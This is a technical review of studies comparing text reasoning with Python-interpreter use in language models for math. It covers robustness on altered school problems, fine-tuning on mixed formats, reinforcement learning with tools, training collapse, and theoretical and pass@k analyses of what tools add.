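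The other 12 models showed no significant drop, but altering the questions may still have had a small effect that 100 templates were too few to detect. The re-evaluation also leaves out recent and proprietary models. GPT-5.4 solved 96.8% of GSM-Symbolic problems in Ni's tests, so any remaining effect on the best current models must be small.

### A thousand pairs of school problems

Kutakh tested whether running code makes a model more robust to altered details. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, answered a random sample of 1,000 altered questions from GSM-Symbolic, along with their originals. It answered each question with three separate prompts (chain of thought, PAL and SBSC), all containing the same eight example problems.

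| Method | Originals correct | Altered versions correct | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| PAL | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| SBSC | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Kutakh had expected PAL to be the most robust because of its advantage on the larger numbers in GSM-Hard, but it was slightly less robust than the other two methods. PAL lost 1.7 points, SBSC 1.4 and chain of thought 1.3, so the largest difference was four problems in a thousand. A chi-squared test comparing the three methods' outcomes gave p = .096. If the methods were equally robust and the test's assumptions held, differences at least this large would occur about one time in ten.

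A ceiling effect makes any benefit from tools hard to detect. Haiku solved almost 98% of the original questions in text, and the numbers in the altered questions were still small enough for it to handle. SBSC had its largest gains where chain of thought solved between 9% and 39% of problems, so this experiment provides little evidence on whether SBSC would help with altered questions that are difficult for the model.

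The 1,000 pairs also come from 100 templates, so each original question appears ten times on average. Kutakh set the model to choose the most likely token each time, which makes its answers to a repeated question nearly identical. One difficult question can therefore produce about ten errors. On the altered versions, SBSC made 16 more errors than chain of thought, and 10 of those extra errors came from two templates.

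Seven of those 10 come from a question about Allan, who has 40 cannoli and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis." PAL and SBSC failed on 9 of the 11 altered versions, while chain of thought failed on 2. Kutakh takes this as a sign that new surface details disrupt code more easily. But the question doesn't make clear whether "the number of cannolis" means the 60 Allan is buying or the 100 he will then have, so the methods may simply have interpreted it differently.

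The chi-squared test assumes independent observations, but the observations here aren't independent. Kutakh notes that all three methods answered the same questions, which usually makes the p-value too high. Counting repeated templates as separate evidence has the opposite effect, so a more suitable test could give either a higher or a lower p-value. The type of model used by Długosz and colleagues would address both problems.

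Results from one model may not apply to others. Kutakh also changed the original SBSC prompt in a way that could have affected the results, removing the comments from the example code to match PAL because clear variable names were, in Kutakh's view, enough for school problems. Singh and colleagues had found that removing comments lowered SBSC's AIME score from 27 to 19. GSM-Symbolic may also have been in Haiku's training data, because the benchmark was public before that data ended. Kutakh suggests that this would help chain of thought most, since a memorized text solution is less useful when the model has to write working code.

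### An error that more steps didn't repair

The remaining 3 of those 10 errors come from the other template, in which Mike has five pen pals and stops corresponding with two of them. The other three each send him two five-page letters a week, and he replies in kind, taking six minutes to write a page. He writes 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 pages a week, which takes 180 minutes, or 3 hours.

Chain of thought and PAL answered this question correctly every time. SBSC gave the wrong answer, 6 hours, all eight times the original appeared in the sample, and it also got three of the eight altered versions wrong. According to Kutakh, the model counted the letters Mike received as well as the ones he wrote. The eight errors on the original are one mistake repeated, but they make up more than half of SBSC's deficit of 15 against chain of thought on the original questions.

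After the model doubles the number of pages to 60, the interpreter correctly converts them to 360 minutes and then 6 hours. No step fails, so the instruction to repair a failed step never applies. Six hours a week is also a plausible time to spend on letters, whereas the mistyped interest rate in the savings problem gave an implausible balance. Returning intermediate results helps with a formalization error only if one of those results looks wrong.

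Some of the errors in the study may be due to wrong reference answers. In one question, Pat wants to fill a 111-foot flower bed with plants that are one foot wide and have 1.5 feet between them. She already owns 17 and must buy the rest for $6 each. The reference answer for her total spending is $342, which comes from dividing 111 by 1.5 and ignoring the width of the plants. With the width included, 45 plants and the 44 gaps between them fill the bed exactly, so she has to buy 28 for $168. All three methods gave about $162, which is one plant too few. Because there were so few errors in total, a few questions like this could affect the comparison.

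### Changed numbers and irrelevant information

Kutakh's results agree in part with an earlier study that changed GSM8K questions in more ways. Li, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Plus*, produced eight versions of each of the 1,319 test questions, using GPT-4 to write them and people to correct them. Some versions have new numbers or an extra operation. Others reverse the question, add irrelevant information or leave out a figure that the solver needs. The researchers measured how much of its original accuracy a model lost:

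loss = 1 − accuracy on altered questions / accuracy on originals

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.25% to 85.58% on altered school problems, a relative drop of 8.2%. On questions with changed numbers, MAmmoTH-Coder-13B, which writes programs, lost 11.8%, while Abel-13B, which reasons in text, lost 14.0%. When irrelevant information was added, two models that write programs lost more (40.6% and 43.9%) than two that reason in text (31.8% and 39.4%).

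These are different models with different training data, so the output format may not be the cause. MetaMath-13B, which uses text, lost almost as much to irrelevant information as MAmmoTH-13B, which uses programs, and the gap between those two was smaller than the gap between the two text models. Li and colleagues also compared prompting methods on the same models, using 120 original questions and their 960 altered versions. Program prompts were the least effective on every kind of alteration for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. This comparison is better evidence against programs on such questions, but the models are now several generations old.

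Irrelevant information causes formalization errors, which an interpreter can't detect. In an example from Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, and five of Sunday's are slightly small. The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. A Python program containing that subtraction would also have returned 185. Across the questions with an irrelevant clause, GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview scored 77.4%. Kutakh didn't test such questions, so it is unclear whether SBSC would handle them better than PAL.

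Li and colleagues did try working in steps without an interpreter. They had GPT-3.5 list the relevant facts, then set one goal at a time, do the calculation in text and check whether it had reached the answer. This raised accuracy on the altered questions to 65.5%, from 62.9% with an ordinary chain of thought. Almost two-thirds of the improvement came from questions with a missing figure, where accuracy rose from 40.8% to 54.2%. On questions with changed numbers, it rose by only half a percentage point.

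## Math models fine-tuned to answer both in text and with code

Kim and colleagues attributed DeepSeekMath's strong chain-of-thought performance on GSM8K and MATH to its heavy training on text solutions. One way to check this is to test models that learned both formats. If such a model still does better with code, too little practice with text is unlikely to be the reason.

### How a model learns a format

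In supervised fine-tuning, a model gets a problem with a worked solution, and training raises the probability it assigns to each token of that solution. For solutions that mix reasoning with tool calls, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ToRA*, use a loss that is essentially

loss = −Σᵢ log P(rᵢ, aᵢ | q, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁, oᵢ₋₁)

where q is the question, r is a piece of reasoning, a is a program and o is its output. The sum covers only r and a, because the interpreter will supply the outputs.

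Training with this loss reinforces both the method of a solution and the format it is written in. If a solution to the savings problem contains `fee = 0.12 * gain`, the model becomes more likely to charge the fee on the gain and more likely to write the step in Python. A model trained on interest problems whose solutions are all programs may therefore learn to write a program whenever a question mentions interest, and get no practice at solving such problems in prose.

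Most math datasets come with text solutions, so researchers have to generate the tool-based ones. Gou and colleagues used GPT-4 for this, much as Kim and colleagues later did for Husky, but allowed it ten more attempts at any question it got wrong and discarded solutions in which a program failed. This gave them about 16,000 solutions covering 98.2% of the GSM8K training questions and 83.1% of those from MATH. They also tried giving GPT-4 the human-written solution as a hint, but stopped because it tended to copy the hint and ignore the interpreter when their results differed.

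*Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger version of this process at Alibaba. The text data covered 1.08 million problems. Earlier models wrote several solutions to each, and the researchers kept correct ones that a reward model (a network trained to score solutions) rated highly. For the tool data, which covered 395,000 problems, they sampled solutions, fine-tuned the model on the correct ones, and sampled again with the improved model. Some synthetic problems had no reference answer, so the researchers chose which solutions to keep by majority vote. A mistake that the model made consistently could therefore have stayed in the data.

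Yang and colleagues then trained each model on both sets together. They followed this with a round of reinforcement learning, so the final scores don't reflect fine-tuning alone.

### Qwen2.5-Math in each format

*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* compares answering in text with answering with code on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The benchmarks include MATH500 (500 problems sampled from MATH), AMC 2023 (40 problems), AIME (30 problems in each exam), and OlymMATH (100 olympiad-level problems).

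| Benchmark | Text (%) | With code (%) | Gain in points | Code score ÷ text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 3.8 | 1.05 |
| AMC 2023 | 45.2 | 59.3 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 8.1 | 25.8 | 17.7 | 3.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.0 | 18.8 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
| OlymMATH | 3.4 | 18.4 | 15.0 | 5.4 |
| Average | 27.3 | 40.2 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

The relative gain grows steadily with difficulty. On OlymMATH, the model solves more than five times as many problems with code as in text. The absolute gain jumps after MATH500, then levels off at 14 to 18 points. Part of that jump occurs because a model that already solves 75% of problems has less room to improve. Code removes roughly 14% to 26% of the wrong answers on every benchmark, with no upward trend. Code therefore makes the most visible difference on hard problems, but the model still fails to solve most of them.

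The model was fine-tuned on far more problems in text than with tools, so extra practice with tools can't easily explain these gains. Memorized solutions can't explain the gain on AIME 2025 either, because that exam was held after the model's release. However, each AIME has only 30 problems. Averaging the scores over 16 attempts per problem reduces the effect of randomness in individual answers, but it doesn't make the 30 problems more representative.

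The sampling method may also have favored code. On every benchmark except MATH500, the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so the model often picked tokens other than the most likely one. That makes a wrong digit more likely in text but doesn't affect the interpreter's arithmetic.

Yang and colleagues' tests suggest that this isn't the main reason. They always took the most likely token for their single-answer scores, and switching from text to code still raised the 7B model's score on OlympiadBench from 41.6% to 55.6%. The switch raised its MATH score only from 83.6% to 85.2% and lowered its GSM8K score from 95.2% to 94.6%. Across seven English benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 67.4% with code, almost as much as the 72B model's 68.2% in text.

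But difficulty alone doesn't predict how much code helps; the type of problem also matters. The 7B model's lowest text score was 37.1%, on the university-level science and math questions of Minerva Math, yet code added only 1.9 points there. On College Math, where it scored 46.8% in text, code added 9.2 points. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* found that code helped considerably with algebra, number theory and combinatorics but hardly at all with geometry, where the hard part is usually finding the right construction.

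On Chinese benchmarks, all three sizes of Qwen2.5-Math did slightly worse with code, by about 1 to 3 points on average. The 7B model had similar text scores on two sets of questions from the gaokao, China's college entrance exam, but code raised its score on the English set from 66.8% to 71.4% and lowered its score on the Chinese set from 66.3% to 62.9%.

The training data may explain this. The text data included 500,000 Chinese problems, but the Chinese tool data came from translating 75,000. The model may have learned to use tools mainly for English problems, although the two exam sets also contain different questions. With a majority vote over eight answers, the model scored higher with code than with text on the Chinese set too (70.8% against 68.1%), so it could often solve these problems with code but did so less consistently.

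### DeepSeekMath and the explanation for Husky's results

DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct also learned both formats. Shao and colleagues report these scores:

| Benchmark | Text (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 83.7 |
| MATH | 46.8 | 57.4 |
| MGSM-zh (school problems in Chinese) | 73.2 | 72.0 |
| CMATH (school problems in Chinese) | 84.6 | 84.3 |

The pattern resembles that of Qwen2.5-Math, with a large gain on the hardest dataset and almost none on school problems.

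DeepSeekMath did about as well with tools as in text on GSM8K, and almost 11 points better with tools on MATH. These results weaken Kim and colleagues' explanation. If training on text solutions had specialized the model in answering these questions in text, it should have done worse with tools. Its developers had also written tool-based solutions for both datasets, so it was trained on both formats.

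DeepSeekMath was trained to use tools in one way, with a single model reading the whole problem, writing code and interpreting the output. Husky's lower score on MATH could come from limited training in its different format, or from dividing the work among several models. Fine-tuning DeepSeekMath on equal numbers of solutions in each format, including Husky's, would help separate these explanations.

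### Equal amounts of training in 2023

Gou and colleagues trained separate Llama 2 models on equal amounts of MATH data in three formats: text only, programs only, and programs with reasoning in text before and after them. The combined format beat text by 29.0 points and programs by 6.7, so programs alone beat text by about 22. GPT-4, prompted without extra fine-tuning, scored 42.5% with text, 51.8% with programs and 61.6% with both.

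Equal training therefore didn't close the gap between text and code. But these were weak models by current standards, and Llama 2 was especially poor at competition mathematics in text. A year later, Qwen2.5-Math gained much less from code on the same dataset, which suggests that the 2023 gap reflected how badly the earlier models reasoned and calculated without it.

ToRA, the system Gou and colleagues built on the combined format, called the interpreter an average of 1.02 times per problem, so it nearly always wrote a single program. The 6.7-point gain from adding text to programs must therefore have come mostly from the text, and it isn't evidence that working in steps helps. One example in their prompt asks for the spherical coordinates of a point, with the angle θ between 0 and 2π. The program returns −π/2 for θ, and the closing text changes this to 3π/2. A model that writes only programs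 would have to anticipate the out-of-range angle in its code.

Results by topic fit this explanation. With Code Llama 7B, adding text to programs raised accuracy from 14.7% to 25.1% in precalculus, but only from 45.9% to 46.9% in number theory. Many number theory answers are plain integers that a program can print in their final form.

### Datasets outside the training set

The three-format test used only MATH, so it doesn't show which format carries over better to other tasks. But Gou and colleagues tested the full ToRA models on datasets they weren't trained on, alongside Llama 2 models fine-tuned on text solutions to GSM8K and MATH. The table gives the unweighted mean of five scores, for GSM-Hard, SVAMP, TabMWP, ASDiv and MAWPS, a group of four simple word-problem sets.

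| Llama 2 size | No math fine-tuning, text (%) | Fine-tuned on text (%) | ToRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 37.7 | 36.6 | 65.6 |
| 13B | 44.6 | 47.6 | 69.2 |
| 70B | 67.1 | 62.4 | 80.9 |

They conclude that fine-tuning on text harms performance on unfamiliar datasets. The 7B and 70B results support this, but at 13B the text-trained model did better than the original. Also, only the original models had worked examples in their prompts.

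ToRA's lead of 18 to 29 points over text training can't be attributed to format alone either. The text models learned from 15,000 solutions included in the datasets, while ToRA learned from 69,000 that GPT-4 and other models wrote. ToRA also had an interpreter during the test, which would have helped with the large numbers in GSM-Hard whether or not its training generalized well.

Yue and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on the text part of MathInstruct, on the program part, and on both. The model trained on both can answer in either format, which helps separate the effect of training from the effect of having an interpreter. None of the five datasets below was in the training data.

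| Accuracy (%) | Trained on text | Trained on programs | Trained on both, answering in text | Trained on both, writing programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 48.5 | 65.0 | 47.3 | 65.1 |
| Mathematics | 9.5 | 46.7 | 9.2 | 41.9 |
| SimulEq | 17.3 | 42.0 | 18.9 | 48.2 |
| SAT-Math | 34.1 | 25.9 | 32.7 | 39.1 |
| MMLU-Math | 39.8 | 28.3 | 39.9 | 44.6 |
| Mean | 29.8 | 41.6 | 29.6 | 47.8 |

Program training carried over better to questions that ask for a number or expression, raising the mean score on the first three datasets from 25% to 51%. The largest gain was on Mathematics, which appears to be the DeepMind dataset where Husky also had its clearest lead. On the multiple-choice questions in SAT-Math and MMLU-Math, text training carried over better. Program training left the model slightly below the original Llama 2, which scored 26.8% on SAT-Math and 29.8% on MMLU-Math.

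The multiple-choice result probably has little to do with mathematical reasoning. A program usually prints a value, which must then be matched to an option. When an answer contained no option, Yue and colleagues asked the model to pick the closest one, a text task that a model trained only on programs had not practiced. When writing programs, the model trained on both formats scored 13 to 16 points higher on the two multiple-choice datasets than the model trained on programs alone. On the three open-ended datasets, their means differed by only half a point.

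Training on programs brought no comparable improvement in text answers. The model trained on both formats averaged 29.6% when answering in text, almost exactly the text-only model's score, so training on programs helped only when the model could write and run one.

The two training sets, however, differed in size and partly in source. MathInstruct has about 184,000 text solutions and about 69,000 program solutions. Nearly half of the text solutions come from AQuA, a multiple-choice dataset, which gives text training a further advantage on SAT-Math and MMLU-Math. When Yue and colleagues added one source at a time in a separate test, adding AQuA raised the SAT-Math score from 29.3% to 42.3% and the MMLU-Math score from 28.7% to 43.1%. Adding MATH to GSM8K raised the Mathematics score from 20.5% to 50.1%. Training on similar questions could matter as much as the format of the solutions, even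 when the test dataset is new to the model.

Other results suggest that skills can carry over between formats in both directions. When Shao and colleagues gave DeepSeekMath further reinforcement learning on text solutions alone, its MGSM-zh score with tools also rose, from 72.0% to 78.4%. In an earlier experiment, they trained small models (1.3 billion parameters) on either code or general text before mathematics. Starting with code instead of general text raised GSM8K accuracy from 19.1% to 21.9% in text and from 14.3% to 17.4% with Python. Compared with training on mathematics alone, training on code and mathematics together raised accuracy with Python from 11.4% to 19.7% but lowered accuracy in text from 20.5% to 17.6%.

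### An equal mix of formats, arranged in two ways

Models trained on both formats can have a different problem if nothing indicates which one to use. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on GSM8K solutions, half in text and half in Python, in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* Each problem had solutions in only one format in one version of the data, and in both formats in the other. The overall mix was the same, so any difference had to come from how the researchers distributed the formats across problems.

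They measured coverage, the share of problems that a model can solve at least once in several attempts, using pass@k. If c out of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 4 correct answers out of 64, pass@1 is about 6% and pass@8 is about 42%.

When each problem had only one format, pass@1 kept rising as training continued, but coverage (pass@k for large k) rose at first and then fell sharply. When each problem had both formats, coverage fell only slightly. The main tests used Qwen2.5-0.5B and EvoLM models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model showed the same pattern.

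Nguyen and colleagues also counted how often each model used code on each test question. Models trained with one format per problem answered some questions almost always in code and others almost always in text, while models trained with both formats per problem continued to mix them. Mixing formats can raise pass@8 without changing pass@1. Suppose a model can solve some problems 30% of the time in code and never in text. If it chooses code half the time on each problem, pass@1 is 15% and pass@8 is 73%. If it always uses code on half of the problems and text on the rest, pass@1 is still 15%, but pass@8 drops to 47%.

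According to Nguyen and colleagues, the models commit to one format because the training data include no explanation of why a particular problem has a solution in code, so the models base the choice on irrelevant details of the question. An experiment with chains of equations supports this explanation. Small models had to choose between two branches at the start, and their coverage shrank during training. When the researchers added a sentence to each solution explaining why its branch was the right one, coverage no longer shrank.

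The GSM8K experiment compares two ways of arranging the formats, so it doesn't show whether text or code is more accurate. Its result also applies mainly to models that choose their own format. Yue and colleagues requested programs with a phrase in the prompt, and Yang and colleagues tested text and tool use as separate modes, so the differences they found can't be due to the model choosing a format poorly.

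## Reinforcement learning with a Python interpreter

In reinforcement learning with a Python interpreter, a model attempts problems while running code, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that ended in a correct answer. It has no worked solutions to copy, whereas fine-tuning on such solutions teaches a model to call tools where its teacher called them. Models trained with reinforcement learning and an interpreter solve many more competition problems than comparable models working in text. Both the tool and the training contribute to this gain, but several well-known comparisons change the two together, so they don't show how much each contributes.

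### How a score for the final answer teaches tool use

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version of this training. The model uses stepwise tool execution, alternating text and code until it answers. A simple program compares the final answer with the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. The model gets no extra reward for calling the interpreter or for writing code that runs.

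Training on these rewards requires the advantage of each solution, which measures how much better it did than expected. Shao and colleagues' method, GRPO, estimates this by comparing several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the model writes eight and two are correct. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.5 / 0.866 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The update makes every token in the correct solutions more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Such groups of solutions are common. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, filtered them out during one training run and discarded 60.7% of all groups.

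ReTool uses an older method, PPO, which estimates the expected reward with a second network. For each token, it maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − w, 1 + w) × A)

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ within a distance w of 1, which usually limits how far one update can change the model.

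As in Gou and colleagues' fine-tuning, the update skips the interpreter's output, so the model doesn't learn to predict it.

A reward based only on the final answer gives sound and lucky solutions the same score. In Claude's solution to the AIME problem about ordered pairs, two counting mistakes canceled out to give the correct answer, 231. That solution would have earned the full reward, and training would have reinforced both mistakes.

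### ReTool

Feng and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model from 2024. They collected text solutions to math problems and had a language model replace the manual calculations with code and its output. They kept the rewritten solutions that had the right format and answer, fine-tuned Qwen on them for two epochs (passes through the data), and then trained it with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a text-only version in the same two stages.

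| Version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| Text, fine-tuning and 1,080 steps of reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Code, fine-tuning only | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Code, fine-tuning and 400 steps of reinforcement learning | 67.0 | 49.3 |

With code, the model scored 27 points higher than the text version on AIME 2024 and 13 points higher on AIME 2025. Fine-tuning on code solutions alone roughly matched the fully trained text version, and reinforcement learning then added 26 and 15 points, respectively. Each score averages 32 attempts per problem, but each exam has only 30 problems, which may be why the two gaps differ so much.

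The text baseline is also weaker than it could be. Feng and colleagues list other text models with 32 billion parameters, and the best of these, s1-32B, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, which reduces ReTool's lead from 27 points to 10. On MATH500, ReTool scored 93.1% and s1-32B scored 93.0%, so the tool gave no clear advantage on easier problems. Feng and colleagues also trained a stronger starting model, a version of Qwen that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and it reached 72.5% on AIME 2024. They don't list its score before this training, so the tool's contribution is unknown.

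ReTool needed fewer training steps than the text version, so it learned more per update. It may not have taken less compute to train, because steps that involve running code don't necessarily use the same amount of compute as steps that don't.

By the end of training, about 98% of the model's solutions contained code, and the code was nearly five times as long as at the start. The model also learned to repair programs that failed, although the fine-tuning data included no examples of this. Repairs were most frequent early in training and became rarer as the model's first drafts improved.

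### A smaller model without the supervised start

*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* skips the fine-tuning stage and applies reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 38,000 problems. The trained model averaged 52.7% on the five benchmarks where Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 27.3% in text and 40.2% with code. The best text-only model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 39.3%. On the olympiad problems of OlymMATH, the scores were 31.6% with code and 11.3% in text. Other teams trained the text models on their own data, so this comparison is less controlled than ReTool's.

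The same paper includes a useful count of how often code failed in 960 attempts at AIME problems.

| Attempts | Number | All code ran | Last piece of code ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 345 | 60.6% | 65.5% |
| Wrong answer | 615 | 36.0% | 40.2% |

In 39.4% of the correct attempts, some of the code failed, and the paper concludes from this that error messages help. But in most of those attempts, the last piece of code failed too, so the answer must have come from an earlier run or from reasoning in text. Only 17 of the 345 correct attempts (about 5%) recovered from a failure and ended with code that ran. Failed code was also more common in the wrong attempts than in the correct ones. The clearer finding is that in 36% of the wrong attempts, every program ran normally, so the interpreter gave no sign of a problem. Tong and colleagues had found the same weakness in single programs,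 where most failures were wrong answers without an error message.

### Why training collapses

Reinforcement learning with tools often breaks down partway through training: rewards fall suddenly, the updates become enormous, and the model may start to write nonsense. *SimpleTIR* (2025) traces this to tokens with very low probabilities. Interpreter output doesn't resemble the model's own writing, and after reading it the model is more likely to write unusual tokens. These become part of the input for the next turn, so the effect grows over successive turns. In one example, the model's text was normal in the first turn, contained improbable passages in the second and third, and was meaningless by the fourth. Training went smoothly when the model was limited to one response with at most one block of code.

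In PPO, a rare token can cause a very large update. If its probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the probability ratio ρ is 10. When the advantage A is negative, the formula uses the lower of 10A and (1 + w)A, which is 10A, so clipping does not limit the update.

*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* identifies two further causes. Software that misjudges where a block of code ends can cut off a solution, and a fixed limit on tool calls encourages the model to settle too early on one way of working. The researchers therefore detected code blocks more strictly and raised the limit from two calls to four during training. The model trained with this schedule scored 42.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.7% for a constant limit of four. Including the interpreter's output in the update lowered the score to 39.7%. Each difference is less than one problem out of 30, so the evidence for each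 change is weak.

The starting point seems to matter more. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, reinforcement learning worked when it started from a model fine-tuned for 8 epochs but collapsed when it started from versions fine-tuned for 1 or 16. After 1 epoch, the model called tools often but not usefully. After 16, it was more accurate than after 8 but had begun to copy its teacher's quirks. Training also collapsed when it made four updates from each batch of solutions, but not when it updated only on fresh solutions.

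Rewarding tool use directly can be harmful. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) tested a small bonus for correct solutions that called Python early, and training collapsed. When every solution to a problem is correct, the main reward is the same for all of them, so it cancels out of the advantage and leaves only the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales the bonus up to the size of an ordinary advantage. About half of the correct solutions get a negative advantage because they used code later than average.

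Lin and Xu fixed this by adding the bonus after computing the advantage and capping the bonus so that correct solutions always kept a positive advantage. On AIME 2025, the model then made its first call after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Its accuracy did not change significantly. This is one of the few tests that increased the number of steps while keeping the model, the tool and the training problems the same.

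### What a tool adds in theory

Lin and Xu also tried to prove that tools let a model do things it couldn't do in text. They start with a model's support, the set of all solutions it could produce:

supp(p) = {y : p(y | x) > 0}

Here x is the problem, y is a complete written solution, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model writes it. Earlier work had shown that reinforcement learning can't add to the support, because it can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes writes. In practice this is a loose limit. A language model gives every token some probability, so its support includes every possible text, however unlikely. Lin and Xu therefore use the empirical support, which sets a minimum probability ε:

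supp_ε(p) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ ε}

Their theorem is that, for some ε and some family of problems, the empirical support of a text model is strictly smaller than that of the same model with a tool. The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary device that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and always gives the same string for the same input. Suppose a solution y* has to include the oracle's output. The model with the tool can look it up. The text model has to guess, so its probability q of writing the solution is

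q(y* | x) = p(y* | x) × 2⁻ᵐ

If p is 0.5 and m is 256, q is about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁸. Any ε between q and p puts y* in the empirical support of the tool model but not of the text model. Lin and Xu complete the proof by noting that the tool model can skip the tool and write anything the text model can.

That last step shows only that a tool model could keep all its text solutions. A model trained to call Python on nearly every problem may write some of those solutions with probability below ε.

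A random oracle also has little in common with a typical math problem. Its output is new information that reasoning can't recover, like a fact in a document the model has never seen. The proof therefore applies better to a search engine than to a Python interpreter, because the output of a deterministic Python program follows from its code and input, and a model with unlimited space could work it out in text.

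### The token budget

However, a model can write only a limited number of tokens. Suppose a solution involves checking every whole number up to ten million. A Python loop for this takes a few dozen tokens. At ten tokens per check, writing out the checks in text would take 100 million tokens, about 6,000 times the 16,384 that Lin and Xu allowed in their experiments.

They define the feasible support under a budget B as the set of strategies a model can carry out within B tokens, including the prompt and everything that passes to and from the tool. Two solutions count as the same strategy if they use the same core algorithm. As Lin and Xu word their theorem, there is one problem size at which text falls short for any budget. This can't be right, because a large enough budget has room for any fixed calculation. Their proof supports the reverse order:

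for every budget B that can hold the program, there is a problem size n_B at which the strategy fits within B with the tool but not in text.

If each check takes t tokens, checking more than B/t numbers in text exceeds a budget of B tokens. With a budget of 16,384 tokens and ten tokens per check, 1,639 numbers are too many.

The theorem limits the number of tokens but not the running time. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a short program to try ten trillion values of m, but the program never finished.

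The theorem also rules out only a particular strategy, so a model may still reach the answer another way. To count the numbers up to ten million that are divisible by 3 or 5, a model could check them all, or it could calculate 3,333,333 + 2,000,000 − 666,666 = 4,666,667 in one line of text. Competition problems nearly always have such a short solution, since contestants have to solve them by hand. A tool can let the model solve the problem without finding it.

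Both theorems concern what a model can generate, but training may never find it. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight samples contains a correct solution less than 1% of the time, so the model will almost never learn anything from that problem. Useful tool solutions are often much easier to find. In *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026), researchers used hints to prompt a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write code. Before any training, the model could solve 36% of the training samples with code but not in text.

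### Coverage with and without tools

To test the theory, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 problems to use Python. They compared it with a text model on two AIME exams and on Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 very hard competition problems. They measured pass@k up to k = 256. With 256 samples per problem, pass@256 is the share of problems that the model solved at least once.

| Attempts (k) | AIME 2024, text / tools (%) | AIME 2025, text / tools (%) | Omni-MATH-512, text / tools (%) |
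|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3 / 78.3 | 51.8 / 68.4 | 35.9 / 51.3 |
| 16 | 83.1 / 90.2 | 76.1 / 91.2 | 55.7 / 72.3 |
| 256 | 90.0 / 96.7 | 86.7 / 96.7 | 68.4 / 82.0 |

The tool model was ahead at every k. By k = 256, its lead on the AIME exams was down to two or three problems, partly because few remained unsolved. On Omni-MATH, the larger and more informative set, the text model needed eight attempts to match one attempt with tools, and was still 14 points behind after 256. The tool model alone solved 15.4% of the problems (about 79), and the text model alone solved 1.8% (about 9).

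However, the tool model was trained with reinforcement learning, while the text model in these curves was the original Qwen3-8B. Lin and Xu had also trained a text model with reinforcement learning but didn't use it here. This mismatch is a serious flaw at k = 1, because reinforcement learning usually raises single-attempt accuracy. The mismatch matters less at large k, since earlier studies found that reinforcement learning adds little to the range of problems a text model can solve.

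The token limit probably also lowered the text model's scores. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Qwen3-8B could write only 10,000 tokens and scored 44.6% on AIME 2024 and 32.5% on AIME 2025. With Lin and Xu's limit of 16,384 tokens, it scored 63.3% and 51.8%. Other settings may have differed, but the size of the increase suggests that an even higher limit would have helped the text model more. The budget theorem's logic implies that a tool's advantage should shrink as the token budget grows.

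### Separating the tool from the training

*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* compares models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without reinforcement learning, each reasoning in text and with code. Code raised pass@k substantially on both AIME exams. But in both formats, the models without reinforcement learning caught up with or overtook the others as k increased. The wider range of solvable problems therefore came from the interpreter, while reinforcement learning made the model more likely to succeed in its first few attempts.

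Xu and Wang found the same division in August 2026 with a much simpler tool. In their task, Countdown, the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, such as making 46 from 3, 7 and 25 (25 + 3 × 7). The tool was a calculator that could evaluate an expression but couldn't search for one. They tested the models on 1,024 new problems.

| Training | Tool | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
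|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Calculator | 35.8 | 73.7 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | None | 50.6 | 66.6 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Calculator | 56.6 | 74.0 |

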